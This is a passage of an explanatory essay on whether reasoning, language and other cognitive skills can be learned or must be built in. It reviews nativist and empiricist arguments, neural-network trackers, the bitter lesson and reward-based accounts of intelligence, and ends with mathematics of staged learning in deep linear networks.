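# Can High-Level Cognitive Skills Emerge from Learning Instead of Being Designed In?

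## What it means for a skill to be learned or designed in

High-level cognitive skills include reasoning, using language, planning, predicting how objects will move and what other people will do, and analogy (noticing that two different situations share a structure). People have argued for more than two thousand years about where these skills come from. Plato claimed that a slave boy with no schooling already knew geometry. John Locke held that knowledge comes from sensory experience. Marcus's *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) follows the dispute up to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued in the 1960s that children could not acquire language as they do without an inborn device for it.

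Nativism is the view that important concepts or knowledge are present before the experience that would teach them, while empiricism is the view that general learning mechanisms acquire concepts and knowledge from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) notes that philosophers still disagree about what "innate" means. Hardly anyone defends a completely empty starting point. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner took it for granted that babies babble and suckle without learning to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose case *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) examines, pointed out that empiricists also assume some primitive concepts are unlearned.

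Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, also argues that if people learn how to learn, at least one learning mechanism must have come first. He concludes that anyone who believes in learning is already a nativist. That follows only if "nativist" means anyone who thinks something nontrivial is innate, a definition that leaves little to argue about. Researchers still disagree about whether what is innate includes concepts, such as "object" or "agent" (the "core knowledge" that some developmental psychologists propose), or only mechanisms for acquiring them.

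The answer determines whether engineers should focus on writing concepts by hand or on collecting experience and improving a general learning method. Machines are less directly relevant to the study of human minds. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) argues that AI bears on the debate between rationalists and empiricists only if AI systems learn as humans do. That condition seems right for claims about how children learn. It is too strict for claims that a given skill cannot be learned from given data, because a machine that learns the skill from that data is a counterexample however it works.

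The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the engineering question its modern form when he suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, and he hoped the initial state was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". But he also allowed for a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. Both machines would learn, but the designer would supply more of the second.

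### How a neural network learns

Most of today's child machines are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights determine what the network does with an input, and they are usually random before training.

Training needs an objective, a formula that scores how wrong an output is. For every weight, a procedure called gradient descent works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

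$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training repeats this step over many examples. The programmer chooses the objective and the examples but never specifies the network's final weights.

In supervised learning, the correct answers come from people or from software that already knows them. Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the standard example, the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...". A language model estimates

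$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens so far. The text itself contains the right continuation, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to it. Nobody labels anything. Yet good predictions depend on grammar, on word meanings and, in this case, on some astronomy, which is why researchers suspect that broad skills might come along with a narrow objective.

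In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. Turing described a child machine trained this way, but noted that a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine. That expectation has held up well, since an engineer cannot tell from the objective and the data alone what a network has learned.

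### What a designer or a genome can supply

A neural network with random starting weights is not a blank slate. In *Innateness and Emergentism* (1998), Bates, Elman and colleagues, who combined developmental psychology with neural-network modelling, treated innateness as a quantity, namely how much of the information in a finished skill comes from the genes. They ranked claims about innateness by how much information each requires the genes to supply.

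The strongest claims that a skill is designed in are about representations, meaning that the knowledge itself is built in. This would require detailed inherited wiring between cortical cells in a brain, or weights that already encode the answer in an artificial network. Strong claims about innate grammar or innate physics depend on such built-in knowledge. Weaker claims are about architecture, meaning the kind of units a system has, the number of layers and which parts connect to which. The weakest are about timing, such as the order in which brain regions mature or a network receives its data.

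One experiment that the group cites separates two of these levels, content and architecture. Touch cortex transplanted into a visual region of the brain developed visual maps in response to its new input, but it still produced the neurochemicals typical of touch cortex, which are part of its architecture.

The group doubted that much representational content is innate, partly because the human brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and, by their estimate, humans have only around $10^6$ genes. (The current count of protein-coding genes is nearer 20,000, which widens the gap.) This argument is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can specify many connections. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), networks whose starting weights came from a compressed artificial "genome" performed better at first than randomly initialised ones, and then improved along the same course.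 A small genome can therefore carry some content, but we can't determine from a gene count how much the human genome carries.

Jeffrey Elman found a case in which timing determined whether a network learned a skill. He trained a small network, with no grammar built in, to predict the next word in an artificial language with clauses nested inside clauses. The network failed when trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when simple sentences came first. It also succeeded on the full language from the start when Elman gave it a rapidly fading memory and lengthened that memory on a fixed schedule, so that only short strings could affect learning early in training.

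Bates and colleagues also list features that people mistake for evidence of innateness. A skill can have its own brain region, or be unique to one species, and still be learned. Chess experts, for example, show different cortical activity at different stages of a game, but nobody takes this as evidence that chess skill is innate.

For machines, it helps to split the list further, with separate entries for the learning rule (which this taxonomy includes under architecture), the objective, the training data and the readout. The readout is the procedure that turns a network's internal state or output into an answer to a task.

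### Three ways to build an object tracker

Tracking means following an object through a video as it moves, turns or passes behind something else. Even for this modest skill, engineers have built systems that differ widely in how much is designed and how much is learned.

*An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) describes SORT, a hand-coded object tracker. A programmer wrote into it the assumption that objects persist and move smoothly. A separate detector draws a box around each object in each frame, and SORT predicts where each box will be next if it keeps moving at constant velocity. It then matches predictions to new boxes by how much they overlap and corrects its estimate with a Kalman filter, a formula that blends a prediction with a noisy measurement.

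Vondrick, Shrivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Emerges by Colorizing Videos*, wrote no such rule. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. As *Deep social neuroscience* explains, this design spares a network from having to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture and a cat on the right are both cats. The training task was to restore colour to grey video by copying it from earlier frames. For each pixel $j$ in the new frame, the predicted colour was a weighted mix of the earlier colours $c_i$:

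$$y_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\, c_i$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ is large when the network's internal descriptions of pixels $i$ and $j$ are similar. To copy the right colour, the network therefore has to find where that part of the scene was before. After training, the researchers supplied an object's outline in place of colours, and the same weights carried the outline from frame to frame. The copied outlines scored 34.6 out of 100 for overlap with the true ones, compared with 22.1 for assuming that nothing moves and 55.1 for the best systems trained on labelled examples. A version trained to colour single images scored 4.7, which suggests that learning from video was essential.

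In *TAPNext*, Zholus, Doersch and colleagues (2025) removed the parts that earlier trackers included specifically for tracking. Their network divides each frame into patches and treats both the patches and the tracked points as tokens. Within a frame, general-purpose attention layers let every token use information from every other token, and training determines how much. Recurrent layers borrowed from a language model carry information forward from frame to frame. When the team inspected the trained network, they found familiar engineering techniques in its attention patterns. One pattern compared a point's appearance with patches across the image, another selected patches by position, and a third linked points that were moving together.

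| Part | SORT | Colouring network | TAPNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how things move | Hand-written | Learned | Learned |
| Architecture | Fixed formulas | Local filters, plus a pointer for copying | Attention within frames, recurrence across them |
| Objective | None | Correct colours | Correct positions and visibility |
| Training data | None, apart from the detector's | 300,000 unlabelled videos | 500,000 synthetic videos with exact answers |
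| Readout | Predicted box | Pointer copies outlines instead of colours | Output layers trained to give coordinates |

From left to right in the table, design partly moves out of the architecture and into the data and the objective, rather than steadily retreating. TAPNext has the more generic architecture of the two networks, but it is also taught more directly, since its objective is tracking itself. Most rival trackers trained on about 11,000 synthetic videos, and Zholus and colleagues found it important to use far more. Some architectural choices still mattered a great deal. When the team replaced recurrence with attention over time, the score on 24-frame clips barely changed (68.4 against 70.0), but on full-length videos it fell from 55.0 to 17.3.

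To understand where a skill comes from, it is better to ask how much each part of the system contributed than whether the whole skill is learned or innate. Researchers can answer this by changing one part at a time. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the architecture, training recipe and type of images separately to find out which of them makes a network's representations resemble those in the human brain.

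### When a skill emerges

Bates and colleagues explain emergence with soap bubbles. A bubble is round because a sphere has the least surface for the volume it encloses, and nothing in the soap specifies roundness. They suggest that a mind could similarly arrive at a grammar that neither its genes nor its environment contains, because the problem of communicating has few solutions.

This analogy is attractive but hard to test. A more usable definition is that a skill emerges when a system learns it without anyone specifying it as a target or building it as a component. Some researchers use "emergent" for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, but under this definition a skill can also emerge very gradually.

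By this definition, tracking does not emerge in TAPNext, because the network was trained to track, but the methods it uses to do so do emerge. The colouring network is closer to a real case of emergence because it was trained to colour, not to track. However, the researchers chose its pointer with tracking in mind, so they built in part of the solution.

Video generators, which learn to produce realistic clips, give a cleaner example. In *Point Prompting*, Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used generators that had not been trained as trackers. They painted a red dot on an object in the first frame, added noise to the video and had the generator rebuild it. The dot usually travelled with the object and often reappeared after the object had passed behind something. A few lines of hand-written code then located the dot by looking for the red pixel nearest its last position. The method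 scored 48.60 out of 100 on a standard test at the original video resolution. The hand-written code alone, following the object's own colour, scored 11.26, so most of the skill came from the generator. At lower resolution, the method scored 42.21, still well below the 66.56 scored by TAPNext, a specialist tracker.

The readout made a large difference here. When the team left out a step that steers the generator away from clips without the dot, the score dropped from 48.60 to 22.03, although the network and its weights were unchanged. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (2025) instead extracted motion information from the internal activity of video generators, also without training them to track. A poor score can therefore mean either that the skill is missing or that the experimenter has not found a way to elicit it.

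### What a good test needs

To show that experience produced a skill, an experimenter has to know what the learner started with and what it experienced. Experimenters can't know either for human infants. They can know what a newborn animal has experienced by controlling everything it sees or hears from birth, a method called controlled rearing, but not what it started with. They can know both for a network trained from scratch. The skill must also be one that nobody trained directly, because otherwise success shows only that the training worked.

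*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes close to meeting all of these conditions. It builds on an experiment in which chicks spent their first week with a single virtual object on a screen. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what an agent moving around in it would see. They trained networks with random starting weights on those images, without labels. They then froze the weights and tested whether a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal signals, could tell the object from an unfamiliar one at viewpoints the readout had not trained on. Unlike the chicks, the readout received labels, so part of the test score reflects that extra teaching.

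Another way to check whether a skill was learned is to run the same test on an untrained network. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave a convolutional network random weights and no training. About 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces than to other images, and those units were enough to support face detection. Finding face-selective units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced them.

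Pandey and colleagues tested their networks before training. Chance was 50%, but the untrained 10-layer network scored 60.1% and the untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%. Under the best-performing training method, learning added 28.8 percentage points to the small network's score and 4.2 to the large one's. Someone who tested the large network only after training would have seen a score of about 80% and could easily have credited all of it to learning.

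## Arguments for and against learning as the source of general skills

The untrained 34-layer network in Pandey and colleagues' experiment scored well above chance, although nobody had given it any knowledge of objects. Such results are compatible with both nativism and empiricism, because both sides expect a learner to start with something. Buckner (2023) points out in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that they also agree that people learn most of their concepts. Following the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, he says the remaining dispute is about how specialised the starting equipment is. A memory that can store any experience is general-purpose, while a detector that responds only to flies and controls only the tongue is highly specialised. Empiricists think a few general-purpose systems are enough, while nativists think learners also start with specialised ones,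 which may or may not contain concepts.

An argument can therefore be sound and still leave the dispute where it was, if all it establishes is that learners need some inductive bias. Marcus has proposed a formula that helps to sort the arguments:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for algorithms, $r$ for the formats in which a system represents information, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. Marcus describes empiricists as setting $r$ and $k$ to zero and $a$ to almost nothing. Buckner replies that this doesn't fit even Locke, who thought people are born without ideas but with the abilities to remember, compare and combine them. The formula also has no term for the objective, which matters too.

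### Why every learner needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, make the need for bias precise. Suppose a learner must label every string of three binary digits with a 0 or a 1. There are eight strings, and the learner has seen the correct labels for five of them. The other three could have any of $2^3 = 8$ combinations of labels, all of which fit the data. Any one unseen string has a 1 in four of these combinations and a 0 in the other four. If all eight are equally likely, every possible learner averages 50% on the unseen strings. In general, with two labels,

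$$\frac{1}{|F_D|}\sum_{f \in F_D} \mathrm{acc}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2},$$

where $F_D$ is the set of all labellings that fit the data $D$, and $\mathrm{acc}(A, f)$ is the accuracy of learner $A$ on unseen inputs when $f$ is the true labelling.

A learner can beat chance only if some labellings are more likely than others and the learner favours those. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore shows that learners need a bias, but not that they need built-in concepts, since a preference for simple rules is also a bias. The theorem's assumption that all labellings are equally likely also fits the real world badly. Most labellings of a large set of inputs have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of labels. The real world has regularities, so a general preference for regularity may help a learner a great deal.

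Buckner's moderate empiricism relies on general biases of this kind. He starts from Locke and Hume's failure to explain how a mind extracts abstract ideas from experience. Deep networks now do some of this, using operations that aren't specific to any subject. They have also succeeded on problems where systems with hand-written, subject-specific knowledge repeatedly failed. Buckner concludes that rational thought probably needs general ways of transforming sensory input, which learning can then specialise, but not innate concepts.

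Marcus objects that these networks contain more innate knowledge than their builders admit. He points to convolution and to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go but was built with tree search and with layer sizes tuned to the game. Buckner accepts tree search and convolution as general because they also work on other problems, but finds the tuned layers more suspect. This suggests testing whether a component still helps when it is moved unchanged to unrelated data. The test won't settle every case, since "object" and "number" are themselves fairly general concepts. Buckner admits that two referees could disagree about whether the same system is "slightly nativist" or "mostly empiricist".

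### Whether genes could specify knowledge

Elman, Bates and colleagues argue against innate concepts in *Rethinking innateness* (1996). They define knowledge as a specific pattern of connections between neurons and doubt that genes specify such patterns, so they conclude that higher-level knowledge is probably not innate. In their view, genes provide a minimal specification, and a long childhood gives the environment time to shape the rest.

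Proponents of learning as the source of general skills cite cases in which a specialised result arose without a specialised cause. For example, when a single network modelling how children learn the English past tense was trained on a growing set of verbs, its behaviour changed abruptly. Psychologists had attributed such changes in children to a switch from memorising to applying a rule.

The group also re-examined the evidence for "grammar genes". A 1990 letter to *Nature* reported that an inherited disorder in a London family, the KE family, mainly damaged regular grammatical endings. The letter's contrast between regular and irregular past tenses rested on four verbs. Fuller tests, published in 1995, showed that the affected relatives did worse on 12 of 13 language tests, scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and nonverbal IQ, and had trouble moving their mouths and tongues.

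The argument is weakest in its definition of knowledge. Elman and colleagues allow that innate architecture and timing might strongly favour particular knowledge, but they don't call that knowledge innate. The philosopher Andy Clark doubts this distinction between structure and knowledge. His *Minimal Rationalism* describes a three-part network that learned to calculate dates from the same data on which an undivided network failed. The division helped the network in a way that built-in knowledge might have. Likewise, a brain could have no innate representation of objects but still have a layout that makes developing one almost inevitable.

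A calculation that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) puts numbers on what genes can specify. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and since each is one of four chemical letters, it carries at most 2 bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 750 \text{ megabytes}.$$

The genome is far too small to specify each of the brain's roughly $10^{14}$ synapses individually, a mismatch called the genomic bottleneck. Storing just one bit per synapse, such as "strong" or "weak", would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Recording which of some 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

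Genes cannot list the brain's connections one by one, but a rule such as "connect each neuron to its thousand nearest neighbours" specifies nearly $10^{14}$ of them in one sentence. A concept may also take little space to encode. SORT, the hand-coded tracker, assumes that objects keep moving at constant velocity, which takes a line or two of code. The genome's limited capacity therefore rules out large stores of innate knowledge, but not an innate concept of an object. Zador himself used the numbers to argue that genes encode wiring rules, and that animals owe most of their behaviour to those rules rather than to clever learning.

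### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, uses the history of AI research to argue for learning. He describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own knowledge, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and methods based on search or learning overtook theirs by using far more computation. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods of discovery, not what people have already discovered. His examples of what to leave out include concepts of space, objects and multiple agents, which come close to those that core-knowledge psychologists consider innate.

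The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human contribution had only moved. People still designed the architecture and the training procedure, and they labeled huge datasets with what they wanted the system to learn. His main example was convolution, which Sutton also mentions as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how much such a notion matters. Brooks also cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argued that no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. The example shows that the network lacked something, but not that an engineer would have to build it in. Self-supervised learning has since weakened Brooks's point about labels, but not his point about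 architecture.

*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the lesson holds where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but that simple methods with built-in expert knowledge do better when conditions change. If so, both sides can cite real successes.

Large language models are an awkward case even for Sutton. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. At least until such systems arrive, the most popular example of the bitter lesson can also be read as evidence for putting in human knowledge.

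The lesson is about which methods work best as computing power grows. Children can't wait for faster hardware or read the whole internet, so the history of AI is much better evidence about how to build machines than about how children learn.

### Whether one reward is enough

Sutton also made a bolder claim with David Silver and two other reinforcement-learning researchers. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, with no separate objective for each. The first premise is that success in a rich environment demands many abilities. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The second premise is that an agent that keeps improving its reward must eventually acquire whatever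 abilities its environment repeatedly demands.

The best example in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, whose reward was zero until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still learned openings, tactics and how to play safe when ahead. The paper also suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter in a rich enough world. Even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion.

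In *TechTalks*, Herbert Roitblat objected that this was too vague to mean much. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes the paper for repeatedly asserting that reward explains each ability without offering specific evidence. The criticism seems fair for the first premise, since one can explain almost any ability after the fact as serving some reward. On the second premise, Silver and colleagues admit that learning may be slow and give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

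*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) compares Silver and colleagues' hypothesis to radical behaviourism. That comparison goes too far, because Silver and colleagues explicitly let the agent build and use internal states.

Other critics question whether one number can represent what an agent should want. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward can produce knowledge and imitation, but not that it can produce the full range of human social and linguistic skill. For example, someone may want to persuade a friend while keeping the friend's trust. If an agent adds up such goals with fixed weights, there can be good compromises that no choice of weights will select. They note that evolution gave animals separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company.

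*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) adds to this worry by proving that some tasks can't be captured by any reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot must turn the same way at two junctions, either left at both or right at both. If both routes earn the maximum reward, then turning left and then right earns it as well, because each turn is optimal on its own. The robot would need a memory of its first turn, or a different kind of reward.

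Even if all these objections failed, the hypothesis would not count against innate concepts, because it is about the agent's objective and leaves its starting state open. Silver and colleagues say that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to flee from a lion before it has had a chance to learn.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for innate content comes from Chomsky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its main steps, which amount to the following:

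1. Each child hears a limited sample of sentences, different from what other children hear.
2. Any such sample fits many grammars, which disagree about sentences the child hasn't heard.
3. Children get little correction, yet they end up agreeing about what is grammatical, and there are some mistakes they don't make.
4. So children must start with information that steers them towards the right grammar.

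Elman and colleagues discuss a good example from the linguist Stephen Crain. "He" can refer to the turtle in "While he danced the Ninja Turtle ate pizza", but not in "He danced while the Ninja Turtle ate pizza". Children hear sentences used with the meanings that are allowed, but nobody tells them which meanings aren't.

As it stands, the argument proves only that children need a bias. Steps 1 and 2 are the no-free-lunch problem applied to grammar. To prove that the bias is specific to language, a nativist must also show that no general bias would pick out the right grammar from the same sentences. Chomsky thought this was obviously true of the simple associative learning that psychologists favoured at the time, but it is much less obvious for stronger learners.

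One way a stronger learner can do without correction is to treat missing sentences as evidence. Suppose a strict grammar allows $N$ sentences, and a loose one allows those and $N$ more. If speakers choose at random among the sentences their grammar allows, each sentence from the strict set has probability $1/N$ under the strict grammar and $1/(2N)$ under the loose one. After $k$ such sentences, the evidence favours the strict grammar by

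$$\frac{(1/N)^k}{(1/2N)^k} = 2^k.$$

If speakers chose at random between two equally likely forms, the odds against a particular one never appearing in twenty sentences would be about a million to one. Real speakers don't choose at random, but a learner can still notice what people never say.

Nativists have a good answer to this as well. They ask where the two grammars came from. When other researchers built a learner that chose between grammars by probability, the linguist Norbert Hornstein objected that its options already contained the rich grammatical structure that Chomsky's argument was meant to establish. Buckner, who quotes the objection, agrees that one has to inspect such models case by case. A convincing reply to Chomsky would need a learner that builds its own grammar from only about as many sentences as a child hears.

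Chomsky's estimate of what is innate has shrunk a great deal. In the 1980s he proposed a long list of grammatical principles, and later perhaps only a single operation, Merge, which joins two elements into a larger one. Buckner notes that Chomsky now seems open to the idea that Merge is useful outside language. If it is, the remaining innate component looks more like a general capacity than knowledge of grammar.

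### Whether anyone can learn a basic concept

Jerry Fodor's argument is more ambitious, because it would show that experience cannot produce a basic concept at all:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it.
2. Forming the hypothesis already requires the concept. Someone who guesses that a new word means "red" must be able to think of red.
3. People can assemble complex concepts from simpler ones, but basic concepts have no parts.
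4. So nobody learns basic concepts.

If this argument were sound, it would establish innate content and not just a bias. But it would also prove too much, because Fodor counted most concepts expressed by single words as basic, so they would all have to be innate. Buckner lists "carburetor" among the examples.

Clark rejects the first premise. A network with random weights has no concepts from which to form a hypothesis, and training adjusts its weights without combining existing symbols into a guess. Yet the result depends on the content of the training examples, so this is real learning and not just the triggering of something already there. Clark doesn't think human infants start this way, but he needs only one case to show that learning without prior concepts is possible.

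A defender of Fodor could say that the network's architecture fixes in advance every function it could ever compute. Clark grants this. But "innate" in that sense would cover everything the network might have learned from any data, including nonsense, so it couldn't explain why the network learned one concept and not another. The argument doesn't prove that all basic concepts are innate, though some of them may be.

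### Systematic thought

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, focused on how people combine concepts. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind works with structured symbols, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could just as well learn one without the other. They concluded that minds must be symbol systems, and that networks could at most be the hardware that runs them.

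People who can think "John loves Mary" can generally also think "Mary loves John", but it is less certain that symbols explain why. Symbols, like networks, don't guarantee systematic thought on their own. A programmer can write a symbol system that accepts the first sentence and rejects the second, so the system also needs the right rules for using its symbols. A network's internal activity can also have structure without separate symbols, as in Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which encode each word together with its role in the sentence.

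The argument also concerns the format of representation ($r$ in Marcus's formula), not innate knowledge. A system could be born with places for "who did it" and "to whom" but have no concept of love or of John. So even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were completely right, a moderate empiricist would have to give up little, provided that the format was general.

Marcus uses the same reasoning to recommend hybrid systems, in which engineers attach a hand-built symbolic module to a neural network. Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, think that systems can learn to use symbols from experience instead. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, they favour the view that symbols began as a cultural invention for communication and only later became part of thought.

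### Core knowledge and starting knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, makes the most direct argument for innate concepts. In a passage that Elman and colleagues quote, she reasons that children must divide experience into objects before they can learn anything about objects. If they use the same principles to divide experience and to reason about objects, they can't have learned those principles from objects. This argument looks like Fodor's circle, but with a more plausible starting point.

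The colouring network described earlier learned from videos that nobody had divided into objects for it. This suggests that a learner can start from something simpler than objects and arrive at something that helps to find them. But the network tracked imperfectly and had some help from its designers, so while it is evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible, it doesn't show how infants come to find objects.

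Spelke's other argument is empirical. An animal that shows an ability the first time it encounters a situation cannot have learned that ability from situations of that kind. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, cites chicks that had only ever seen a triangle in full view. When part of the triangle was hidden, they treated it as a complete triangle and not as separate pieces. She concludes that the ability to complete partly hidden shapes is innate in chicks and may be in humans.

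The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute if it means only that chicks don't have to learn from hidden objects. But the chicks had spent two days looking at a visible object, and a general visual bias towards continuous shapes might produce the same result without any concept of an object. The evidence for humans was more mixed, since newborns failed a similar test that four-month-olds passed. Spelke herself wrote that positions between the two extremes were more plausible than either. Her main complaint was that psychologists took any improvement with age as evidence of learning when it could also come from maturation.

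Marcus also argues that because chimpanzees raised among humans don't develop human minds, humans must have something innate that chimpanzees lack. This is surely right, but the comparison doesn't show what that something is. Marcus thinks it is most likely a set of learning mechanisms. He also cites taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill after eating avoids that taste for a long time. This evolved bias toward learning one specific kind of lesson is a good example of a specialised learning system, though it doesn't require an innate idea of poison.

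In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues noted that people learn new tasks from little experience, whereas the networks of the time needed enormous amounts. In one comparison, a network had about 924 hours of experience with each Atari game, and the human player had about two. Lake and colleagues attributed much of the difference to people's "start-up software", such as an intuitive understanding of objects and of other people's goals, and recommended giving machines something similar.

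The comparison overstates the human player's advantage, because the human had been seeing and handling objects for years before playing the game. Lake and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether such knowledge is innate or learned early in childhood. Matthew Botvinick and other DeepMind researchers agreed that machines needed these abilities, but wanted agents to acquire them through general architectures and algorithms, with as little hand engineering as possible. The argument therefore shows that prior knowledge makes learning faster, but not where that knowledge comes from.

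### What each side predicts

Buckner suggests settling the matter by comparing systems built with innate abstract knowledge to systems built with only general ways of learning. Spelke's standard for animals is to credit learning only when different environments produce different knowledge. Together with the arguments above, these proposals yield testable predictions.

| Observation | If general learning is enough | If learners need innate concepts |
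|---|---|---|
| Animals raised in different surroundings | Basic concepts vary with what the animals experience | Basic concepts appear anyway, at the first relevant encounter |
| A general network given a child's experience | It acquires the child's skills | It falls short until someone builds in the missing concepts |
| More data and computation | The advantage of built-in concepts shrinks | The advantage remains, especially in unfamiliar conditions |
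| Mistakes with new combinations | Further training removes them | They persist without a built-in way of handling symbols |

According to Browning and LeCun, nativists hold that deep learning will never reach human-like reasoning without a built-in way to manipulate symbols, however much computing power it gets. Patel pointed out to Sutton that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the nativist prediction. But these models learned from vastly more words than any child hears, so a nativist can still argue that innate concepts let children learn from so much less.

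The second row of the table is therefore more informative, although a failure there would be ambiguous. A network might fail because it lacks an innate concept, or because a camera recording leaves out touch, movement and the ability to choose where to look. To tell which, an experimenter would have to add the concept in one version and the missing experience in another. A success would be easier to interpret, as long as the designers hadn't built the concept into the architecture or the readout.

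## Mathematics of how gradual learning produces sudden new abilities

Children often seem stuck on something for a long time and then improve quickly. A nativist can explain this by saying that a part of the mind has just matured. The past-tense network described earlier changed abruptly without any part maturing, but its growing set of verbs may have caused the change. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) provided a stronger demonstration in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, keeping the data, learning rule and architecture the same throughout. They used a network simple enough that they could solve its learning equations exactly.

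### Modes of the data

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties, such as "can fly". It has two layers of weights, $W^1$ and $W^2$. Its units only add up weighted inputs, so the network is linear and its prediction for input $x$ is $W^2W^1x$. A single layer could compute everything these two can, so the extra layer affects only how the network learns. Training is ordinary gradient descent from tiny random weights.

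Saxe and colleagues showed that learning in this network splits into separate parts, one for each "mode" in the data. A mode is a pattern that pairs a distinction among items with the properties that go with it. For example, the data might describe a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). One mode captures what all four have in common. Another separates animals from plants and pairs that distinction with moving and having roots. A third separates the canary from the salmon, and a fourth separates the oak from the rose.

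Mathematically, the modes come from the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between items and properties:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T$$

For each mode $\alpha$, $v^\alpha$ gives each item's position on the distinction, $u^\alpha$ gives each property's position, and $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the data the mode explains.

### Why learning comes in stages

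Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a mode. It starts near zero and ends at $s$. Because a signal passes through both layers, $a$ is the product of the mode's strength in each of them. If both strengths equal $w$, then $a = w^2$. Gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to the remaining error and to the strength of the other layer, so $\tau\, dw/dt = w(s-a)$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale. It follows that

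$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

The factor $s-a$ slows learning down when little error remains. The factor $a$ also makes it slow at the start, because neither layer can learn much until the other passes on a signal. The resulting curve is S-shaped, and a mode that starts at $a_0$ reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}.$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$, three modes of different strengths develop as follows:

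| Strength of mode ($s$) | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned | 50% learned with only one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 0.69 |

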